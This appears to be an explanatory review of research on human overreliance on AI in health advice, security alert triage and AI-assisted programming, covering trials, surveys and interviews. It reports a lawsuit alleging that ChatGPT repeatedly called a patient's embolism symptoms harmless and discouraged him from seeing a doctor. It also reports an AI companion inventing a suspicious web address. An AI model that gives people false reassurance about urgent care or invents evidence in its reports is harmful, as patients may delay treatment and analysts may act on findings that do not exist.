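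Participants also imagined themselves as the patient and rated how likely they were to follow the advice. The average ratings were 3.85 for low-accuracy AI answers, 4.00 for high-accuracy AI answers and 3.68 for doctors' answers, again with no significant difference. Participants were also inclined to seek medical attention after reading a low-accuracy answer (3.66), so those who intended to follow the advice would not necessarily have relied on it alone. The ratings were hypothetical, since no participant was ill or acted on the advice.

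Answers labelled "low accuracy" were also not necessarily inaccurate. The physicians could answer yes, maybe or no to whether an answer was accurate, and three maybes and a yes were enough to class it as low. They also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians, who did not know who had written each answer, found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the doctors. If some of the "low accuracy" answers were about as good as the doctors', people who rated them equally were not making a mistake. The experiment is good evidence that lay readers cannot tell who wrote an answer, but weaker evidence that they trust bad answers too much.

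Chatbot users usually know they are reading an AI's answer, which may make them more cautious. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) surveyed 142 people and found that they trusted health information more when a language model had written it, but less when it carried an AI label, regardless of the real author. They also cite *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, in which people were less willing to follow advice they believed came from an AI. But in Shekar's third experiment, labels made little difference overall. A "doctor" label raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but not in the low-accuracy ones.

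*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* suggests that familiarity with technology doesn't help people spot false medical content from an AI. Practice may not help either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 lay people in Britain viewed 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, and their trust came no closer to the AI's real accuracy as they went along. The participants never learned which assessments were right. Many chatbot users don't get that feedback either, because when a complaint clears up by itself, they can't tell whether the advice was good.

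Pouyan Esmaeil Zadeh, who studies information systems at Florida International University, found that people rated chatbot advice as trustworthy and helpful even in scenarios that would normally need a professional's judgement. FIU Business' *trust in AI medical advice may outpace its safety* quotes his explanation: "People tend to trust AI responses because they are well written and confident." He suggests that this trust may lead people to delay care, but the ratings do not measure delay.

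### What happens when people use a chatbot to decide

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested decisions rather than ratings. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios about someone with symptoms at home. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

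The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the chatbots, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

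Overreliance can't explain most of this gap, because much of the loss came before the chatbots had given any advice worth accepting or rejecting. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time in conversation with participants, down from 95% when they had the full text. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message left out information the chatbot needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked.

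Participants lost even more correct answers after the chatbot had suggested a relevant condition, and at most about 35% of their final answers included one. Copying out every condition the chatbot mentioned would have about doubled their score, because the scoring did not penalise wrong conditions. Failing to use the chatbot's correct suggestions is closer to underreliance, but it is also a failure of communication, since the chatbots did not make clear which suggestion mattered most.

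The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on the list. Participants therefore did only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions, and they both kept wrong suggestions and dropped right ones.

The transcripts show some likely causes of overreliance. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Someone who saw only the second answer would have had little reason to doubt it. Another user explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But some users steered the conversation away from the chatbot's mistakes, and one withheld a symptom to test its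 suggestions later. Bean and colleagues did not record what participants thought before the conversation, so the experiment cannot show how often a chatbot led someone to abandon a correct answer.

Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were, and those with chatbots did so no more than the controls. This is some evidence against the fear that chatbots keep people from seeking care they need, at least for these common conditions. The experiment took place in autumn 2024, and current models are much better. But better medical knowledge alone would not fix the main problem, because the 2024 models already did well when they had all the details. Newer models would have to get those details from the user and make the important part of the answer hard to miss.

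### How good is the advice in an emergency?

The most serious error a health chatbot can make is undertriage, or treating a case as less urgent than it is. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Soon afterwards, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms.

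ChatGPT Health undertriaged 33 of the 64 emergency responses, or 52%, by recommending a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. Those responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so the 52% is not an error rate for emergencies in general. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, ChatGPT Health made no such errors. It also made the opposite mistake, sending people to a doctor in 65% of responses about complaints that they could have watched at home.

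In the test, ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four letters and could not ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same vignettes to six other models. On the four emergency vignettes, the models undertriaged 17% of the time under the original rules and 50% of the time when they answered patient-style messages in their own words. Every free-text answer counted as undertriage recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as less urgent than the emergency department.

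The real rate is therefore uncertain. In 60% of the free-text answers, whether to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reasonably point out that conversations work this way, and that a single-message test cannot account for it. But this leaves part of the triage to the patient, and someone alone at home may not know how much breathlessness warrants more urgent care.

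Tests differ on which emergencies chatbots get wrong. Esmaeil Zadeh assessed AI consultations in 200 simulated cases and found that the AI performed well on routine complaints but was much less accurate on acute ones, including heart attacks and strokes. Ramaswamy and colleagues, however, found no errors on strokes. Differences in the models or in how the cases were written could explain the conflicting results.

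Recent models still vary a good deal in how accurately they judge urgency. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 test on breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of high-risk cases in 8% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%, based on 50 responses per model. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models reached 89% accuracy overall and generally recognised the cases that needed immediate care.

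Patients are even less likely to notice an omission than a false statement. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces* tested answers about shingles. All the chatbots had good median scores for accuracy, yet the researchers classed 66 of 230 answers as potentially unsafe. Often these answers did not say clearly enough when to get urgent help, for instance if the rash affected the eye. A doctor would notice the missing warning, but a patient would need to know about the danger already.

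Safety features can be just as hard for users to predict. In one of Ramaswamy's vignettes, a man reported suicidal thoughts and a possible method. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions that described only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that also included normal test results.

### What people do after asking

KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a US poll by a health policy research organisation, found that 32% of adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. According to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, about 42% of those who had used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a doctor or other professional. Some of them may have had no reason to follow up, such as someone who asked how to treat a blister, so the 42% is not a rate of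 overreliance.

A survey by West Health and Gallup comes closer to measuring a change in behaviour. As shown in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, it asked whether people had skipped seeing a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of information or advice from AI. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, estimate that about 14 million had, or roughly one US adult in twenty. Only 4% of those who used AI for health information strongly trusted its accuracy, so strong trust is unlikely to be the reason most people who skipped a visit did so.

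The 14 million figure includes everyone who reported following the advice, whether or not it harmed them. Some avoided an unnecessary appointment and others may have missed a diagnosis, but a survey cannot distinguish the two groups. People may also be wrong about what they would have done without the chatbot.

Records of what patients did are rarer, and they suggest that many people ignore urgent advice. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* includes a study by Judson and colleagues of an AI triage tool. In that study, 53% of the patients the tool classed as emergencies had no emergency department visit within 48 hours. Some may have found help elsewhere, and others may have rightly judged the tool too cautious. In another study in the review, 60% of users who received needlessly urgent advice intended to follow it. None of the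 studies reported serious harm from AI triage, but not all of the tools were like today's general chatbots.

Individual cases show that the harm can be severe. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes a ChatGPT user who was hospitalised with bromism, a form of poisoning, after following advice on how to eat less salt. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI over a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, that put him in intensive care in July 2025. His lawsuit, which Yarza Navarro-Schär describes in *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly called his symptoms harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor while the people around him urged him to go to hospital. If these allegations are true, he gave the chatbot's advice more weight than theirs.

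### The case for asking a chatbot

Many people turn to a chatbot because a doctor is expensive or hard to reach. HealthDay (2026) reports that among Americans who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a visit and 14% said they could not pay for one. Others wanted help outside office hours. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses chatbots to decide whether a problem is worth taking time off for.

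Most people do not replace doctors with chatbots. About eight in ten US adults sought health information from a professional in the past year, and in the Gallup survey, 59% of those who used AI for health information were researching before an appointment. Chatbots can also prompt people to seek care. According to FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions*, 22% believed that AI had helped them identify a concern sooner.

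Chatbot advice should be compared with what people would do without it. Suppose 200 people who need urgent care for breathing problems consult a chatbot that underestimates the urgency of 8% of high-risk cases. If they describe their symptoms as fully as the test cases did, it would misdirect 16 of them and give the other 184 suitably urgent advice. If all 200 would have gone to hospital anyway, the chatbot can only do harm. But if half would have stayed at home, it could get many more people to hospital than it keeps away. Nobody has good figures for what these people would do, which probably depends on whether they have insurance or a family doctor nearby.

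In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues advise people to go straight to medical care for worsening or concerning symptoms such as chest pain, shortness of breath or a change in mental state, but do not tell them to give up health chatbots. Patients can apply this rule without having to judge whether a chatbot's answer is right. It would cover the asthma attack in the researchers' test, but would be less help to the patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, who was very thirsty, nauseous and urinating often, and might not have considered those symptoms an emergency.

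## Do security analysts check what AI tools tell them?

Security analysts can check an AI's answer much more easily than most patients can. They can search the logs, look up a suspicious address or phone the employee whose account triggered the alert. But they have hundreds of other alerts to review, nearly all of them false alarms. In a randomised trial at Microsoft, analysts questioned an AI agent's warnings about as much as they would have without it, but often accepted its judgement when it wrongly labelled a threat harmless.

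### How an alert moves through a SOC

Detection software compares activity on an organisation's computers and network with a set of rules and raises an alert when something matches. The alerts go to a central system where analysts can search the logs behind them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of analysts. The first triages alerts, the second investigates whatever looks serious, and the third hunts for hidden intruders. The first tier either closes an alert or passes it up. According to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), a closed alert may get no further review. If an analyst closes an alert about a real attack by mistake, the attack can continue unnoticed.

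Most first-tier work is fetching information. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts at a university who copy an internet address from one browser tab to the next as they look up its reputation, search the logs for the device that contacted it, identify the device and find its owner. Deciding whether this information indicates an attack takes a small fraction of the time. An AI tool that does the fetching can therefore save a lot of work, but an analyst who wants to check its answer thoroughly has to do the fetching again.

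In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts generated at an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Its nine-person security operations centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, although from 2020 an automatic system dealt with some of them. About 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were "benign triggers", in which the rule correctly matched activity that had a legitimate explanation.

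Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, give the example of a rule that flags an outdated version of Java on a machine where the company has chosen to keep it. The alert is accurate, but only someone who knows about that choice can tell that it doesn't matter. Better detection software would not remove such alerts unless it also had information about the company's practices. Real attacks are also rare, which adds to the problem, as in the earlier example of a detector that raises about 1,000 false alarms for 10 true ones. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), some teams respond by narrowing the rule, which permanently silences the alert, even when it would have been correct.

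Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with the network alerts, four triggered no alert that would have revealed them.

### Alert fatigue

Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue by three things a SOC could measure: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious, and the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Fatigue sets in when at least one of these exceeds what the SOC can tolerate. Tired analysts suppress whole categories of alerts, skim the queue by severity, or rely on the tool's severity score. Relying on the score is a form of overreliance that can occur even when the tool doesn't use a language model.

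Fatigue can also lead to underreliance. In 2013, attackers broke into the American retailer Target and installed malware to steal customers' credit card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a detection tool Target had bought for $1.6 million found the malware and raised an alarm. The security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff were sceptical of the alarm, and note that most SOCs avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrust the tools.

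The evidence that fatigue makes analysts less accurate is weaker than often assumed. Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, cite research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms common, but they found few quantitative experiments on security analysts. Ndichu and colleagues rely mainly on analysts' own accounts. SOC staff interviewed by Kokulu and colleagues did not consider false positives a major problem. A likely explanation, from Alahmadi and colleagues, is that analysts distinguish benign triggers from alarms with nothing behind them, while researchers tend to count both as false.

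### Microsoft's phishing trial

Employees at large companies report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that reads each reported email, judges whether it is malicious and gives a short explanation. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested the agent with 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft.

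The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created errors for analysts to catch by reversing its verdict on some emails and attaching a plausible explanation. For example, Bono paired a malicious email that impersonated Microsoft 365 with the explanation the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

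Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent had correctly flagged four as malicious and correctly cleared 19, and the other two carried planted errors, one in each direction. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of an AI.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the five flagged emails first. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
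- The "blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but with no verdicts and no mention of an AI.

Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email. Those who made a good-faith effort were paid $35 to $85, depending on their combined rank for speed and accuracy.

With the agent, analysts could find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if it made no mistakes, as on the original 93 emails, and they reviewed only the emails it flagged. When the agent made mistakes at the rate planted in the study and 20% of the emails in the queue were malicious, the figure was 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from not reading the emails the agent had cleared, and the other 17% came from seeing its verdicts and explanations.

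Microsoft left out "per minute" when it announced the agent's general release, writing that the agent "identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts", which is a much bigger claim. In the trial's best case, the share of malicious emails that analysts caught rose from 79% to 88%. The announcement also cites a 77% improvement in accuracy, measured by a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged emails that were real attacks. Most of this improvement follows from the assumptions, because analysts who see only the emails flagged by an error-free agent cannot raise a false alarm.

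To study how analysts responded to the verdicts, Bono compared their judgements on all 25 emails, including those that the agent had called harmless.

| Agent's verdict | Truth | Aware group agreed with the verdict | Control group made the same judgement unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
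| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 46% | 17% |

Analysts did not automatically accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts. They accepted 54% of the wrong ones, but the control group misjudged 48% of the same emails without any advice, so the emails' suspicious appearance explains most of these errors. "Harmless" verdicts had a much larger effect. Analysts who saw them correctly cleared far more harmless emails, but they also missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had called harmless, compared with 17% in the control group.

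Over a queue of 25 emails, the "harmless" verdicts led each analyst to raise about four fewer false alarms and miss about 0.3 more attacks. This was a good trade-off under the trial's scoring, which counted one malicious email as much as four harmless ones, so the analysts may have been responding sensibly to their incentives. A company that would lose far more from a missed attack than from four false alarms would want them to behave differently.

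Each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind, so every percentage for wrong verdicts is based on just over 50 decisions. The 29-point gap in missed attacks is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The evidence about wrong "malicious" verdicts is weaker, because a ten-point effect could easily go undetected in a trial this small.

The order of the emails also complicates the comparison. The aware group reached the emails marked harmless only after the five flagged ones, when some analysts may have been tired or no longer expecting an attack. The blind group's miss rates could show how much of the gap was due to the order, but Bono reports these rates only for the other two groups. The order may also partly explain why the aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails, since most of those came at the start, when people were still getting used to the task.

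### Is it safe to skip the "harmless" verdicts?

Microsoft designed the released agent to close emails it classifies as harmless and pass on only the malicious ones. Bono endorses this arrangement, arguing that analysts gain little from reviewing the closed emails because they mostly agree with the agent. But analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had classified as harmless, so the value of a review depends on how long it takes and how much harm a missed attack does.

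Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, which is close to the rate in Microsoft's sample. An agent as error-prone as the one in the trial would correctly flag 96 attacks, wrongly flag 24 harmless emails and call the remaining 880 harmless, including 24 attacks. Analysts who reviewed those 880 would catch about 13 of the 24 attacks, if they did as well as in the trial. That would raise the share of all attacks caught from 70% to 81%. At 1.8 minutes per email, the aware group's average for harmless ones, the review would take about 26 hours, or two hours per additional attack caught. (The paper labels its times as seconds, but they are almost certainly minutes, because nobody could examine and judge 25 emails in 50 seconds.)

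Other assumptions give very different answers. Microsoft has said that reviewing a harmless email can take up to 30 minutes, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations*. At 30 minutes per email, catching each additional attack would take 34 hours. If the agent missed only 2% of attacks instead of 20%, analysts would find one or two attacks in the same 880 emails. They would also wrongly flag about 120 harmless emails, which someone would have to deal with.

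Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that the average data breach costs $4.88 million. If an analyst's hour costs $100, two hours of review per attack would pay for itself if more than about one in 24,000 missed phishing emails led to a breach of that size. At 34 hours, the threshold would be about one in 1,400. The trial has no data on how often missed emails lead to breaches, so it can't show whether either amount of review would pay for itself at a given company.

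The 54% is uncertain. The planted errors were attacks that the agent had in fact recognised, and an email that really fools the agent may also fool people more often. On the other hand, the briefing gave analysts a good reason to relax. It was accurate, since 19 of the 20 "harmless" verdicts in each queue were right, but the same agent missed one malicious email in five. Analysts might have checked more carefully if they had heard the second figure instead of the first.

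Analysts also missed attacks through underreliance, a problem that the debate about "harmless" verdicts can obscure. They rejected 12% of the correct "malicious" verdicts. In the example, they would dismiss about 12 of the 96 attacks that the agent had correctly flagged, nearly as many as they could catch by reading all 880 other cases. A second look before anyone overrules a warning might therefore be an easier way to catch more attacks.

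Still, if nobody opens the emails that the agent has cleared, the company is unlikely to learn how often the agent is wrong. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and the paper's recommendation matches how the product already works. To Bono's credit, the paper also includes the figures that count against the recommendation. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* now extends the same approach to alerts about user accounts and cloud services, where accuracy on phishing emails is a poor guide to how well the agent will perform.

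How many attack alerts an AI dismisses as harmless depends heavily on how the AI works. Tsegai and colleagues gave LLM agents 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity, 225 of them caused by an attack, and let the agents search the logs. They tested five common agent designs, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. With the best of the five, about one in twelve dismissed alerts came from the attack. In the researchers' own design, one agent challenges another's conclusion and a third decides between them. This design missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, and about one in 145 of the alerts it dismissed came from the attack. It also sent more alerts to human analysts, 18.4% compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others.

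The weaker agents often treated a search that found no related activity as proof that an alert was harmless. After such searches, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An analyst who reads "no related activity found" in a report therefore needs to know where the AI searched. These rates may not apply to other attacks, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning.

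### What people in SOCs say about checking

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees included analysts, engineers, managers and staff who test defences by attacking them, and all had experience with LLMs. They rated five risks of using LLMs in a security operations centre (SOC): invented information, bias, declining performance, data leaks and overreliance. Overreliance received the highest rating in almost every interview.

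Participants most feared missing an attack. Research on security operations centers has focused for years on false alarms, but as people hand more decisions to an LLM, they worry more about the attacks it misses. The security chief of a large company told the researchers, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." This fits Microsoft's trial, where the agent's reassurances misled analysts more than its warnings did.

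One SOC manager expected checking to fade gradually. People find that an LLM works in daily life and then at work, "so at one point, they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" The manager predicted that after enough skipped reviews, the LLM would be making decisions that nobody had consciously handed over. The manager had not seen this happen, but a few participants admitted that they did not always verify an LLM's output. Microsoft's trial could not have detected a gradual decline in checking, because it took analysts less than an hour on average.

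Most participants wanted LLMs to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to a person. That is reasonable when a missed attack does much more harm than a wasted review, but it would also add to the false alarms that wear analysts out. One analyst argued for letting LLMs act on their own in some cases, because a delay can do more harm than a mistake. If the software wrongly locks someone's account, an administrator can unlock it the next day. This argument applies to false alarms but not to missed attacks, which are harder to undo.

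Many participants were willing to adopt LLMs despite these fears because they felt they had little choice, since attackers use LLMs too and competitors are investing in them. An engineer whose SOC already used LLMs in some areas said, "The pressure to adopt is immense." A company with more than 150,000 employees had used an LLM for "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when the same account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

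Nearly all participants recommended connecting the LLM to the organisation's own documents and data to reduce mistakes, but only one reported doing so. Several wanted to train a model on their own data, but none had. Human review was more common, and one engineer described experienced colleagues who cross-checked the LLM's output by hand. Many also wanted the LLM to give its reasons and sources, although one warned that its explanations can be persuasive even when its answers are wrong.

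Interviews can't establish how carefully practitioners check AI output, and Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have exaggerated their thoroughness. The researchers also put overreliance on the list that participants rated and defined it as a loss of necessary oversight, which may have raised its rating. The ranking is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but not of how often overreliance lets an attack through.

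### AI companions in working SOCs

Two groups of researchers have introduced AI tools into working SOCs and observed how analysts used them. For the first study, *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) spent six months with the security staff of a multinational company. One of their tools wrote search queries for the company's logs. Its first version filled in generic or invented values, and analysts complained that it disrupted their work. They had good reason to reject that version, and they used the tool more after the researchers let them supply the relevant logs and added examples from the analysts' own investigations. The study doesn't measure how many of the improved tool's errors they caught.

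Banstola and colleagues have better data on checking. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC for about 14 months and built an AI companion that investigates an alert and drafts the closing report. It can look things up but can't change anything in the SOC's systems. In the final four months, its use was optional for experienced analysts, who were briefed not to treat its output as authoritative. The study compares the companion's drafts with the reports that six analysts filed on 108 alerts.

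Analysts reused some or all of the companion's text in 91% of the reports, but they kept its verdict in only 67%. In 34 reports they deleted the action it had recommended, though they usually kept most of its evidence. Analysts often had context that the companion lacked. For example, it repeatedly marked a certain kind of encrypted connection as uncertain, and analysts closed 15 of these alerts as benign because students at the university regularly set up such connections.

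The analyst reversed seven of the companion's verdicts outright, each time from "malicious" to "benign". In one case the companion was clearly wrong, because it had treated a mention of known malware in the alert's documentation as a sign that the malware was on the machine. Banstola and colleagues regard the other six as judgement calls. On another alert, the companion invented a suspicious web address that looked just like a real finding. The analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from.

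Analysts used the companion much more once they could verify its evidence quickly. At first it reported its search results as text, and in four weeks analysts used it for only three of the alerts in the study. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, which the language model could not have made up. Use began to rise, and in the final four weeks analysts ran nearly half of the SOC's alerts through the companion. Other changes during that period, such as a new report layout, may have contributed.

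Banstola and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since analysts read the drafts, changed them and caught errors. But the corrections mostly made the companion's conclusions less alarming. The companion called 38 alerts benign, and the published counts imply that analysts agreed every time. All 38 verdicts may well have been right, but nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts, so the study can't show whether analysts would catch a false reassurance, the error that misled so many participants in Microsoft's trial.

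The conditions also favoured careful checking. Only experienced analysts had access, they chose which alerts to give the companion, and its builders worked alongside them. Banstola and colleagues add that the companion was not "officially sanctioned", so analysts used it at their own risk and had reason to be cautious. The researchers don't know whether analysts would stay as cautious if management formally approved it. Towards the end of the study, one of the most frequent users told them, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

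## Does AI help give programmers a false sense of security?

Programmers can test AI-written code by running it, but that only shows whether the code does its job. A security flaw usually lets an attacker do something the code wasn't meant to allow. A login page with a serious flaw can still log people in, so programmers who judge code by whether it works can feel confident in unsafe code, whether or not they used AI. Researchers have therefore tried to measure whether AI makes code less secure and whether it makes programmers more confident in that code.

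### The first experiments

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) reported both effects in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* They gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for short programming tasks where it is easy to leave a security flaw. They randomly assigned 33 of them to use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The other 14 worked without AI, and everyone could search the web.

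| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

On the database task, 36% of the AI group wrote code that put the user's input directly into the database command, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. Only 7% of the control group made this mistake.

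On every task, the AI group rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group did. Within the AI group, people with insecure answers tended to trust the assistant more. On the file task, their average trust rating was 4.0 out of 5, compared with 1.5 among those with secure answers. This doesn't prove that trust caused the flaws, because people who know more about security may both distrust an assistant and write safer code. But some participants mistook working code for safe code. One tested the assistant's message-signing code, saw it pass and submitted it with a security flaw. Another put off testing, saying, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now."

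The evidence that the AI made the code less secure is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The control group had only 14 people, so a single person is 7% of it. After the researchers adjusted for programming experience and security training, the effect across all five tasks fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). No single task reached significance after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

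In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found less cause for concern. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which memory mistakes are common and dangerous. Half received suggestions from another Codex model. Their rate of serious security bugs was at most 10% higher than the control group's, so any increase was small. Of the bugs in the AI group's code, 63% were in lines the students had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their one task in C.

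### Professionals with newer assistants

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 professional developers. Each wrote one Java program with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security.

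In one experiment, developers wrote programs with and without Copilot. None of the programs was fully secure, and Copilot made no significant difference to their security. Most developers were still confident in their code. They judged their own program insecure in 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and in 3 of 44 with it, which was not a significant difference. These developers had a false sense of security even without Copilot, and the experiment was too small to show whether Copilot added to it.

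On the harder Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. A program that doesn't work is unlikely to reach users, so by helping developers finish more programs, an assistant can increase the amount of insecure code in use even if it doesn't make each program less secure.

Only two developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. The researchers later reopened the conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code using security best practices. It fixed 13 of 14 cases in which the program could fall back on an outdated encryption standard. But it added a missing check of the server's identity in only 42% of cases and overlooked several of the flaws in the Gmail programs.

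Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, had 159 freelance and other developers build a small web application with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Working programs scored an average of 1.81 out of 5 for security without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not significant, but they do not suggest that Gemini made programs less secure. About 40% of the programs written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those written with it. More than 90% in every group had a flaw that lets a malicious website send requests in a user's name. Programming experience had a clearer effect than Gemini did.

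These two experiments give little reason to think that AI assistants make professionals' code less secure. But the developers in them wrote short programs and directed the AI closely, and many people no longer program that way.

### How secure is the code that agents write?

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex (now the name of OpenAI's agent) explore a project, write the code and test it with little supervision. People who "vibe code" describe what they want, leave the rest to an agent and rarely inspect the code.

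*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Depending on the model, 73.6% to 91.3% of the results worked, but the best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1% of tasks. In one task, an agent running the model Kimi K3 wrote a feature for importing files. The agent ran 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden functional tests. The code failed all four security tests because a malicious file could make the program create objects of the attacker's choosing. A user who accepted the code because it passed the functional tests would have had no warning of this vulnerability.

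Wu and colleagues retested four models with one added sentence asking for secure code. The sentence raised the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's results that were both working and secure from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two of the other models improved by about 16 percentage points, and the third barely changed.

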